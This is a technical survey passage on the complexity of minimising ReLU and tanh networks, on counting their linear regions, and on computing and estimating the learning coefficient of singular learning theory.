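Computing the exact minimum number of units is NP-hard even with one input, by reduction from subset sum. Given positive integers and a target T, we build a function whose slope changes equal the integers and whose slope on the far left is −T. With n integers, n units are enough exactly when some of the integers add up to T. A list of which way each unit faces is a certificate, so deciding whether r units are enough is NP-complete. This hardness matters little in practice, because we can count the hyperplanes in polynomial time and the count is never more than two below the minimum. Tanh networks avoid the problem because reversing a tanh unit only changes its sign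 and leaves no linear term.

For deeper networks, Wurm calls a network minimal if no network with fewer units computes the same function. He proves that deciding minimality is in the class Π₂ᴾ. The opposite question, whether a smaller equivalent network exists, is then in Σ₂ᴾ. It has the form

there is a smaller network M such that, for every input x, M(x) = N(x),

where N is the given network. In an NP problem, the only search is for the certificate. Here the natural certificate is M, and checking it requires a second search, for an input on which M and N differ. That second problem is the coNP-complete equivalence problem. For the proximate rank of tanh networks, by contrast, a certificate takes only polynomial time to check, so a single search is enough.

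Wurm's proof has a gap. Its algorithm guesses the smaller network, but Wurm doesn't show that the network's weights can be written down in polynomial space. This isn't obvious for a deep network, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The proof works if we limit the number of digits in each weight.

Wurm leaves open whether the minimality problem is Π₂ᴾ-hard. In the satisfiability reduction above, the network needs no hidden units if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least one otherwise. Deciding whether r hidden units are enough is therefore coNP-hard, even for r = 0, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum number of hidden units within any finite factor unless P = NP.

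Pruning a network one unit at a time is also hard. Wurm shows that if the network may contain units that pass their input on unchanged, deciding whether a given set of units can be deleted without changing the function is as hard as equivalence checking, even when the set contains only one unit. A network may also not be minimal even if each of its units is individually necessary. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), deleting either unit changes the function, but deleting both does not.

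Some problems of this form are known to be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᴾ. Myrisiotis (2026) mentions the minimisation of logical formulas in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* and adds results for a network problem. Given a list of numbers, a limit on the number of units and a target function, the problem is to decide whether some network that takes its weights and biases from the list meets the target. This is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the network must match a Boolean circuit on every Boolean input, even with only four units, counting the output. It is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the network must approximate a given ReLU network to within 1 on the unit cube, even if the network being built has no hidden units.

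Exact agreement with a ReLU network on all real inputs is easier for any fixed limit on the number of units, because it amounts to one NP condition and one coNP condition. Its exact difficulty is unknown when the limit can grow with the input. These results don't settle Wurm's question, because part of the difficulty comes from having to use the listed numbers, whereas the weights of a smallest equivalent network are unrestricted.

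### Minimising the number of units under a tolerance

Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, argues that finding the smallest network is NP-hard even if it only has to be close to the target rather than exactly equivalent to it. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so the proof is worth checking before we rely on it.

The input is a ReLU network of any depth that computes a target function F of d variables, together with a tolerance ε. The task is to find the smallest total number of hidden units in a network with two hidden layers whose function Φ satisfies

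(∫ |Φ(x) − F(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p) < ε.

The exponent p is fixed and at least 1. With p = 1, the left side is the volume between the graphs of the two functions.

The integral covers all of d-dimensional space and Lee's targets are zero outside a bounded region, so Φ must itself have a finite norm (the same expression without F), which rules out nonzero constants. Lee then uses a result from *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020), which shows that a network with a finite norm computes the zero function if no hidden layer has more than d units. If a network with two hidden layers and a finite norm has at most d + 1 hidden units in total, either one layer is empty, which makes the network constant, or each layer has at most d units. The network must be zero in both cases, so a nonzero one has at least d + 2 hidden units.

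A direct argument also works for networks this small. Suppose first that the weight vectors of the first layer don't span all d dimensions. Then moving in some direction doesn't change any unit's input, so the output is constant along every line in that direction and its norm is either zero or infinite.

The only other case is a first layer of exactly d units with independent weight vectors, followed by a single unit. The output is constant on the infinite region where all first-layer units are inactive, and this constant must be zero for the norm to be finite. If the output is nonzero elsewhere, at least one active first-layer unit moves it away from zero. We can raise that unit's value indefinitely while keeping the others fixed, and the output never returns to zero, so the norm is infinite.

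The bound is sharp for d = 1, where ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) is a single peak made from three units.

Lee's reduction encodes all n variables of a satisfiability problem in the binary digits of one input. The target network extracts the digits one at a time, so its depth grows with n. It then penalises violated clauses much as Stargalla and colleagues do. With three variables and d = 1, the assignment (0, 1, 1) corresponds to inputs within 1/128 of 7/16. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the target equals 1 on that interval. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this part of the target is zero everywhere.

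In general, each satisfying assignment produces a box of volume ν = 2^(−n−d−2) on which the target is 1. Lee sets the tolerance to ν/2 and adds a bump of height ν/4 elsewhere so that the target is never exactly zero. The bump's norm is at most ν/4, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, the zero network is within the tolerance and the optimum is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the zero network is too far from the target, so the optimum is at least d + 2.

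The hardness thus comes entirely from detecting whether the target differs more than negligibly from zero. Lee emphasises that the targets are nonzero, but the tolerance is large enough to hide the bump that makes them nonzero. The proof doesn't show that it is hard to choose between 500 and 1,000 units for a function that clearly needs several hundred. The tolerance is also tiny, about 5 × 10⁻³² with 100 variables and one input.

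The value d + 2 depends on integrating over all of space. On the unit cube, *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) shows that layers of width d are enough to approximate any function with one output and a finite norm, if d is at least 2. Park and colleagues need width d + 1 over all of space. If we restricted Lee's problem to a bounded domain, a single unit could be nonzero and have a finite norm. The same reduction would then separate an optimum of 0 from one of at least 1, so the problem would still be hard. Lee's construction also shows that a single input is enough for hardness if the target can be deep.

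### Counting linear regions

Since 2014, researchers have often measured the expressive power of a ReLU network by its number of linear regions, which are the pieces of input space on which the network's function is affine. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature that don't always give the same number.

Two of these definitions depend on the network's parameters. An activation region is the set of inputs for which a particular set of units is active, and a proper activation region is one that isn't confined to a lower-dimensional slice. The other four depend only on the function the network computes. An affine region contains all inputs that share an affine formula, even if they lie in separate areas. Under the definitions of open and closed connected regions, each separate area is its own region, and the two definitions differ in how they treat boundaries. A convex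 region must also contain the line segment between any two of its points, so a single connected region may have to be divided into several convex ones.

The function ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. It has four connected regions but three affine regions, because the two flat parts share a formula. Adding a unit that switches at x = 5 with outgoing weight zero creates another activation region but changes none of the function-based counts. For one small network with two inputs and six hidden units, the six definitions give counts ranging from 3 to 7.

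Stargalla and colleagues show that for networks with one hidden layer, we can decide in polynomial time whether there is more than one linear region, under all six definitions of a region. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six. The class #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates an instance has, such as the number of satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting certificates is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

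The reduction starts from a set of different hyperplanes through the origin and the problem of counting the cells into which they divide space. We choose a point inside one cell, make a ReLU unit for each hyperplane that is active on the side containing this point, and add up the units' outputs. Every cell then has its own affine formula, so all six definitions give the number of cells. For three inputs, take

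ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

The network's regions correspond to the 3! = 6 possible orders of its inputs by size. If we include only some of the pairs of inputs, the number of regions depends on the graph whose edges are those pairs, and Nathan Linial proved that counting the regions is then #P-complete. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count well for networks with one hidden layer.

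Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under the four function-based definitions. This follows from the satisfiability reduction above, whose network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least two otherwise.

Approximating the number of linear regions is also hard. We can take k copies of that network, give each its own inputs, and add their outputs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is still one region. If it is satisfiable, each copy has at least two affine functions, and their combinations give at least 2^k regions. With n inputs in total, this makes it NP-hard to approximate the number of regions within a factor of roughly 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0. With three or more hidden layers, it is hard even to approximate it within a factor of 2^n.

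These counts can be very large, but computing them doesn't always take much memory. For both kinds of activation region, an algorithm can go through all combinations of active units with a single counter. For affine regions, storing every formula found so far would take too much space, so Stargalla and colleagues go through all affine formulas with coefficients up to a certain length and, for each one, search for a region that has it. This takes exponential time but only polynomial space. For convex regions, they don't know whether any finite algorithm exists.

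Linear regions may be easier to count in trained networks. Stargalla and colleagues cite evidence from Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that networks trained by gradient descent have relatively few regions, and suggest looking for faster algorithms for such networks. But having few regions doesn't by itself make counting them easy, because some of the hard instances in Stargalla and colleagues' work also have relatively few.

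### Where the difficulty comes from

The table lists the main results for these measures and for tanh networks. In the rows on the smallest network, r is a given number of hidden units.

| Question | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do two networks compute the same function? | ReLU, one hidden layer | In P |
| | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | coNP-complete |
| Can r hidden units compute the same function? | tanh, one hidden layer | In P |
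| | ReLU, one hidden layer | NP-complete, but easy to within two units |
| | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | coNP-hard; in Σ₂ᴾ if weights have limited length |
| Does approximation over all of space take at least d + 2 units? | Deep ReLU target, approximated with two hidden layers | NP-hard (Lee) |
| Is there more than one linear region? | ReLU, one hidden layer | In P |
| | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | NP-complete for the four function-based definitions |
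| How many linear regions are there? | ReLU, one hidden layer | #P-hard |
| | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | NP-hard to approximate for the four function-based definitions |
| Is the proximate rank at most r? | tanh, one hidden layer | NP-complete |

Some other measures are also hard to compute, but for different reasons than proximate rank. In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, we can't easily tell from the weights what function the network computes, or even whether that function is zero. Any measure of the function that distinguishes zero from everything else is therefore hard to compute too. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, lossless compression gives us the structure of the function in polynomial time, so the rank is easy to compute. The problem becomes hard only when we search for a nearby parameter of lower rank.

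Depth accounts for much of this contrast. With one hidden layer, recognising the zero function is easy for ReLU units too. Counting regions remains hard there because a short list of bends can describe a function with exponentially many pieces. The position is less clear for deep tanh networks. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the function of such a network determines its weights and biases, up to reordering the units and changing their signs, provided the weights and biases are generic. That condition excludes networks with duplicate units, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find the smallest equivalent of a compressible network.

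Extending proximate rank to ReLU networks with two hidden layers would combine the two difficulties. Computing it at radius zero would already require finding the smallest equivalent network, and a positive radius would add a search through nearby parameters. Even an upper bound would be hard to verify if we were given a smaller network and had to check that it was equivalent. We can avoid that check by building the smaller network through steps that provably preserve the function, such as merging identical units.

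## The learning coefficient and its exact computation

The learning coefficient, a measure based on a parameter's neighbourhood, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded around 2001.

The theory treats a network as a statistical model in which a parameter w determines a probability distribution over outputs for each input x. In regression, this is usually the network's output f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise. The loss L(w) is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the true outputs, averaged over the data distribution, and Lₙ(w) is the same quantity averaged over n training examples. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus its minimum. If the noise has variance 1 and the network can represent the true function, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between f(x, w) and that function.

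### Why counting weights fails

In classical statistics, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a model with d adjustable numbers by (d/2)·log n. Its derivation assumes that the excess loss curves upwards in all d directions near the best parameter. The Fisher information matrix describes this curvature. In regression with noise of variance 1, its entry for two weights is the product of the derivatives of f with respect to those weights, averaged over inputs. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and this matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise.

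Neural networks are singular. One example is the one-hidden-layer tanh network from earlier sections, with terms aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ). If aᵢ is zero, changing bᵢ or cᵢ has no effect, so the derivatives with respect to both are zero. If two units are identical, the derivatives with respect to their outgoing weights are the same function. If bᵢ is zero, the derivatives with respect to aᵢ and the output bias are both constant in x. Each of Sussmann's conditions for compressibility therefore makes the matrix degenerate, and the bowl has at least one flat direction.

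The converse also holds if the inputs are spread over an interval. The argument that proved Sussmann's theorem, which uses the points where tanh becomes infinite, also shows that all 3h + 1 derivatives are linearly independent at an incompressible parameter. So for this architecture, BIC's assumption about curvature fails exactly at the losslessly compressible parameters.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

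Let V(t) be the volume of the set of parameters whose excess loss is below t. Watanabe proved that, as t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The theorem assumes that K is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and that parameter space is bounded. A lower λ means that more parameters fit well at small t, so the model is simpler.

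For a single weight w with K(w) = w², the excess loss is below t when |w| < t^(1/2), an interval of length 2t^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, because a d-dimensional ball of radius t^(1/2) has a volume proportional to t^(d/2). If K is a sum of terms that share no weights, its λ is the sum of the λ values of those terms.

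Now fit the network a·tanh(bx) to data whose true function is zero. For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so K is close to a constant times a²b². Constant factors don't affect λ, so we need the area of the region where |ab| < s, with s = t^(1/2). Let both weights lie between −1 and 1. In the quarter where both are positive, every b is allowed when a < s, which gives an area of s. For larger a, b must be below s/a, and integrating s/a from s to 1 gives s·log(1/s). The total area is

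4s·(1 + log(1/s)) = 4·t^(1/2)·(1 + ½·log(1/t)).

So λ = 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. Counting weights would instead give d/2 = 1. At t = 10⁻⁶ the area is about 0.032, roughly 10,000 times the area of about 0.000003 for a regular model with K = a² + b².

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe λ as a kind of fractional dimension. Picking out the parameters with excess loss below t takes about −log₂ V(t) bits, up to a constant, so halving a small tolerance t requires about λ more bits.

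The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a parameter w*, which must be a local minimum of the loss, applies the same definition to a small ball around w*. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the parameters with the lowest loss.

### The free-energy expansion

The learning coefficient takes the place of d/2 in the penalty. Bayesian statistics compares models by their free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole data set when we average over its parameters. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the expansion as

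Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded random term,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter. The volume law explains its form. With n examples, we can't reliably tell apart parameters whose excess losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the parameters that still fit occupy a volume of about V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) gives the second and third terms.

For the network a·tanh(bx) fitted to zero with n = 50,000, log n is about 10.8 and log log n is about 2.4. BIC's penalty for the two weights is 10.8, but the correct penalty is 5.4 − 2.4 = 3.0, apart from the bounded term. BIC therefore tends to reject singular models that it should keep.

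Lau and colleagues apply the expansion to the ball around a single minimum, with its own loss and LLC. This gives a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region of parameter space has a loss 0.001 higher than another but an LLC lower by 5. The simpler region has the lower free energy as long as 0.001·n is less than 5·log n, which holds up to about 55,000 examples. With more examples than that, the more accurate region has the lower free energy.

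Watanabe also proved that the average excess loss of Bayesian prediction on new data falls as λ/n. This is the best theoretical reason to expect λ to be related to generalisation. But the result concerns predictions averaged over all parameters in proportion to how well they explain the data, and gradient descent returns only one parameter.

### How compressible parameters lower λ

A compressible parameter has a flat direction, and every flat direction lowers the upper bound on λ. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) quotes a theorem from Watanabe that gives this bound. If we can divide the weights into two groups so that changing the second group alone never changes the loss near w*, then λ is at most half the number of weights in the first group. We can make a smooth change of coordinates before dividing the weights.

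For the tanh network, suppose the data come from the network's own function plus Gaussian noise, with inputs spread over an interval. At an incompressible parameter, the model is locally regular, so the LLC is exactly (3h + 1)/2. At a compressible parameter, there is at least one flat direction, so the LLC is at most 3h/2. Since lossless compression is fast, we can quickly decide whether the LLC is below (3h + 1)/2, but not how far below.

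We can use parameters A and B from the first section to illustrate how to find the learning coefficient. Both compute 5·tanh(x) with two units and no output bias, so each has six entries and the regular value is half that, 3.

- At B, the unused unit's incoming weight and bias are free, and the other four entries change the function in independent ways. The LLC is 4/2 = 2.
- At A, where the units are identical, three quantities matter to first order: the total outgoing weight and the weighted averages of the incoming weights and of the biases. Shifting outgoing weight between the units has no effect. In the remaining two directions we pull the incoming weights or the biases apart while keeping their averages fixed. If p and q are the sizes of these changes, the function changes only by terms like p² and q², so the excess loss grows like (p² + q²)². It is below t in a disc with radius proportional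 to t^(1/4) and area proportional to t^(1/2), which adds 1/2. The LLC is 3/2 + 1/2 = 2.

Counting only flat directions would give A an LLC of 5/2 instead of 2. A network with a single unit has an LLC of 3/2 for the same function, so the redundant unit adds 1/2, whereas its three parameters would add 3/2 in a regular model.

The saving grows quickly with the number of redundant units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and explains it as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of incoming weights on the redundant units, and the demand is the number of their outgoing weights. The prices are the orders of the nonzero terms in the activation's Taylor series, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input and one output, the shop stocks one item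 at each price. We buy the cheapest items first, fractions allowed, and half the amount we can buy is the bound on the redundant units' contribution to λ.

For 100 tanh units with one input, fitted to the zero function, the budget is 100, which covers ten items because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. Kurumadani's bound is then λ ≤ 5, compared with 100 for half the number of weights. The bound equals the known exact values when there is one input, but the true value can be lower when there are several.

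### How λ differs from proximate rank

Unlike proximate rank, the learning coefficient depends on the data. For example, if the model is a·tanh(bx) at a = 2 and b = 1, and the true function is 2·tanh(x), the LLC is 1 when the inputs are spread out. If every input has the same nonzero value, only one combination of a and b affects the loss, and the LLC is 1/2. A weight attached to an always-black pixel can prevent a merge under proximate rank, but it adds nothing to λ because it never affects the loss. This dependence on the data is useful when we care about performance on that data, but λ doesn't measure complexity that would only show on unusual inputs.

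λ also depends on the choice of loss. If we fit a·tanh(bx) to zero, with no noise in the outputs, and measure error by its fourth power, the excess loss becomes proportional to a⁴b⁴ and λ halves from 1/2 to 1/4.

Proximate rank depends on the units of measurement, but λ does not. If we express an input in centimetres instead of metres, the weights on that input shrink by a factor of 100, and hidden units that were too far apart to merge may merge at the same radius. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

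Two parameters that compute the same function can have different LLCs, just as they can have different proximate ranks. An example is a network of two tanh units without biases, fitted to the zero function. If the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are 1 and 2, the excess loss is a nondegenerate quadratic in the two outgoing weights, and the LLC is 1. If the incoming weights are zero and the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, the function is close to (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)·x, and when this term vanishes, the remainder is cubic in the incoming weights. The loss squares both terms, so the linear term contributes 1/2 to the LLC and the cubic term contributes 1/6, for a total of 2/3. Proximate rank can't take fractional values because it counts units.

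The most important difference is that λ has no radius. That removes an arbitrary choice, but it also makes the exact value as fragile as exact rank. If we change one incoming weight of A from 1 to 1.001 and the data come from the resulting network, the parameter is incompressible and its LLC is 3. But a single unit can approximate this network with an excess loss below 10⁻¹³. For tolerances well above that, the volume still shrinks as if λ were 2, and we would need more than 10¹³ examples before the true value had any effect. For a trained network, the behaviour of V(t) at realistic tolerances is therefore more informative than the limit that defines λ. In practice, the number of examples sets a scale, much as the radius does for proximate rank.

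### Resolution of singularities

The general method for computing λ exactly is to find coordinates in which K is a single product of powers. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the formula. Suppose that in the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d, up to factors that are never zero,

K = u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d),

and the change of coordinates stretches volumes by |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. For a²b² no change of coordinates is needed. Both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, as before.

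The bowl K = w₁² + w₂² isn't a product, but substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into one, u²(1 + v²), in which the factor 1 + v² is never zero. The substitution multiplies areas by |u|, so the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the regular value for two weights. This substitution, called a blow-up, replaces the origin with the set of directions leading out of it. A second substitution, with w₁ and w₂ swapped, covers the remaining directions and gives the same ratio.

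Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that repeated blow-ups always reach such a product, which is why λ exists and is rational. *Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) bounds the work of carrying out the blow-ups using the Grzegorczyk classes, a hierarchy of increasingly fast-growing functions. The class E² contains all polynomials, E³ contains towers of exponentials of any fixed height, and E⁴ contains towers whose height grows with the input. For a problem in m dimensions, the bound lies in E^(m+3), so for a network with six weights, such as A or B, it lies in E⁹.

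This is only an upper bound, and it is far too pessimistic in low dimensions, since polynomial-time algorithms resolve the singularities of curves. Dimension seems to be the main obstacle to a better general bound. A follow-up paper, *Effective resolution of singularities* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2025), gives explicit bounds, to which the number of dimensions contributes far more than the degree of the polynomials. That is discouraging for networks, where the dimension is the number of weights. The paper's setting also doesn't quite match the one needed here, because it uses algebraically closed fields such as the complex numbers, while λ is defined over the real numbers.

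### Newton polygons

For some functions, we can read λ off the exponents. Given a polynomial K(x, y), we plot a point (α, β) for every term x^α·y^β, add everything above and to the right of each point, and take the convex hull, which is called the Newton polygon. If the diagonal enters it at (δ, δ), the candidate for λ at the origin is 1/δ.

For x⁴ + y², the boundary is the line from (4, 0) to (0, 2), and the diagonal crosses it at δ = 4/3. This gives λ = 1/δ = 3/4, which matches the sum 1/4 + 1/2. For a²b², the only point is (2, 2), so δ = 2 and λ = 1/2.

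The method can fail if the flat direction isn't parallel to an axis, and in networks it often isn't. If two identical units have outgoing weights that differ from their original values by x and y, the excess loss is proportional to (x + y)². The polygon gives λ = 1, but taking x + y as a new coordinate shows that the true value is 1/2. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) extends the method to more variables. In general, the method gives an upper bound on λ, which is exact under a condition that rules out cancellations like the one along x = −y.

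Sums of squared monomials always meet the condition. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) restates the theorem, which holds for any number of variables. Finding where the diagonal enters the polygon's higher-dimensional counterpart is a linear programming problem, so when K is such a sum, we can compute λ in polynomial time, even with thousands of weights. The hard part is finding coordinates in which K has this form.

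### An exact algorithm for two weights

With two variables, Alexander Varchenko's 1976 method can always find the right coordinates by repeated substitution, but it may need infinitely many substitutions. For example, K = (y − xy − x)² is zero on the curve y = x/(1 − x), whose power series is x + x² + x³ + …, and each substitution removes only one term of the series. The successive candidates for λ are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach the true value of 1/2 but never reach it.

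Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, solve this problem with what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. It takes a polynomial with rational coefficients and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the Newton polygon and δ.
2. Check the polynomials formed by the terms on each edge. If none has a root repeated more than δ times, return 1/δ.
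3. Otherwise use the repeated root to choose a substitution y → y + bx^p, and start again.
4. If the number of substitutions reaches a limit, stop and return 1 divided by the number of times the root is repeated.

The limit is (d_y + ½)·d_x, where d_x and d_y are the highest powers of x and y. In the example, the limit is 5, and the algorithm correctly returns 1/2. The total running time is polynomial in the degrees and the number of digits in the coefficients.

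Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied the algorithm to small networks that raise each unit's input to a fixed power r. All layers share one matrix, built from two weights, and the true function is zero. With r = 2, λ is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 for one to five layers. Adding layers makes the model simpler by this measure, probably because repeating the weights makes the loss flatter at the origin. The five-layer computation took 220 seconds, mostly to write out the polynomial. With r = 3, it had not finished after more than an hour.

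Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network. These examples are an exception, though a very small one. The method also works on a two-dimensional slice of a larger model if we freeze all other weights and can replace the loss on the slice with a polynomial that stays within constant factors of it. Finding such a polynomial may require new techniques for ordinary activations such as tanh.

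### Deep linear networks

For networks of realistic size, the exact learning coefficient is known only in special cases, and the most useful of these is the deep linear network. It has no activation function, so its output is the input multiplied by a series of weight matrices. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape is still singular because many sets of matrices have the same product.

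Aoyagi gives a formula, first published in 2024, for the global λ and its multiplicity. The formula needs only the widths of the layers and the rank r of the true linear function, in the sense of matrix algebra. Subtract r from every width, and let M₁, …, M_(ℓ+1) be the smallest of the results, chosen by a rule that compares each one with the sum of the set. If S is their sum, and a is the whole number from 1 to ℓ that leaves the same remainder as S when divided by ℓ, then for input width H_in and output width H_out,

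λ = r(H_in + H_out − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − (M₁² + … + M_(ℓ+1)²)/4,

and the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The first term is half the number of dimensions of the set of matrices of rank r. The other terms are the cost of the unused width.

With one weight per layer and r = 0, a two-layer network computes abx, and its excess loss is proportional to a²b². In the formula for λ, ℓ = 2, S = 3 and a = 1 (this a is not the weight), so λ = 1/8 + 9/8 − 3/4 = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, which agrees with the area we calculated. The table gives λ for networks in which every layer has width 10.

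| Rank of the true function | λ with 2 matrices (200 weights) | λ with 5 matrices (500 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 47 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

Halving the numbers of weights would give 100 and 250. The learning coefficient rises with the rank of the function, as a measure of complexity should. Adding layers lowers it unless the rank is full.

The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, but it has two limits. It assumes that the true function is linear and that the network can represent it, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains. It also gives the global λ, which is the minimum of the LLC over all optimal parameters, so the LLC at the parameter that training finds may be higher.

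Aoyagi's 2025 paper extends the approach to ReLU networks by treating each activation region separately. As a general algorithm this could be slow, because there can be exponentially many regions. But that doesn't prove λ itself is hard to compute, since there may be a way to find it without listing the regions.

### Is the learning coefficient hard to compute?

As far as the published literature shows, nobody has proved a hardness result for computing the learning coefficient of neural networks, whereas there is an NP-completeness theorem for proximate rank. There is also no known fast general algorithm, so whether the problem is hard remains an open question.

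Part of the reason may be that the problem is awkward to state, because a decision problem needs a finite input and λ depends on the whole distribution of the data as well as on the weights. We could supply K as a polynomial with rational coefficients and ask whether its λ at the origin is at most some threshold. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues decides this in polynomial time for two variables, but they know of no algorithm for an arbitrary number of variables that avoids resolution of singularities.

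The corresponding problem over the complex numbers is better understood. Algorithms find the complex version of λ from the largest root of the associated Bernstein–Sato polynomial, although the algebra can take doubly exponential time. Morihiko Saito showed that −λ is also a root of this polynomial in the real case, but it need not be the largest one, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which root it is.

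Upper bounds are easier to justify than exact values, as they were for proximate rank. If we can find k independent flat directions at a parameter with d entries, its LLC is at most (d − k)/2. To show that the LLC equals this bound, we have to rule out slower growth, like the fourth-power growth at parameter A, in every remaining direction.

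## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling

For most networks nobody can compute the LLC exactly, but we can estimate it by perturbing the trained parameter at random and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues use the formula

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here w* is the trained parameter and Lₙ is the mean loss on the n training examples. The average is over parameters w near w*, drawn with probability density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)), so parameters with lower loss are more likely.

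With n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the sampled parameters have an average loss 0.001 higher than the trained parameters, the estimate is about 72. Because nβ is so large, an error of only 0.0001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 7.

### Why the formula gives λ

The formula follows from the volume law. Suppose for now that we know the excess loss K exactly, and that the volume of parameters with excess loss below t is c·t^λ. The volume between t and t + dt is then proportional to t^(λ−1)·dt, and the sampling density multiplies it by exp(−nβt). The average excess loss of the samples is

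∫ t^λ·exp(−nβt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1)·exp(−nβt) dt = λ/(nβ),

and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For a single weight with K = w², for instance, the samples are Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average of w² is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2, as it should be.

The samples have an excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so the estimate describes how the volume shrinks around that tolerance, while λ describes how it shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. This can be an advantage. For example, the slightly altered version of parameter A has an exact LLC of 3, but with a million examples the samples have an excess loss of about 0.00003. That tolerance is far too coarse to detect the alteration, so a good sampler would return a value close to 2.

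The multiplicity m lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For K = a²b² with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With a million examples, perfect sampling would give an estimate of about 0.42, and the estimate would approach 1/2 only slowly with more data.

In practice we use a β smaller than 1 because we have the training loss Lₙ instead of K. At β = 1 the samples stay so close to w* that random differences between the training loss and the expected loss are about as large as the rise in loss we want to measure. A smaller β spreads the samples out, which makes the rise grow faster than the random differences.

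The choice of β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's 2013 work on the free energy. The free energy equals the average of nLₙ(w) at some β between 0 and 1, and Watanabe proved that the average at β = 1/log n gives its leading terms. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, the remaining random error in the estimate is of order √(λ/(2·log n)). For λ = 72 and a million examples, this is about 1.6. Squaring the number of examples would only reduce it to about 1.1.

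### The algorithm and its cost

Exact sampling from this density is impractical, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Take a batch of m training examples, compute its average loss and gradient at w, and record the loss.
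3. Subtract (ε/2)·(nβ·gradient + γ·(w − w*)) from w, then add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T recorded losses.
5. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The gradient pulls w towards lower loss and the noise pushes it away. If the steps are small enough, these effects balance so that the samples follow the desired density. The term with γ pulls w towards w*. It multiplies the density by exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2) and is meant to keep the samples near w*.

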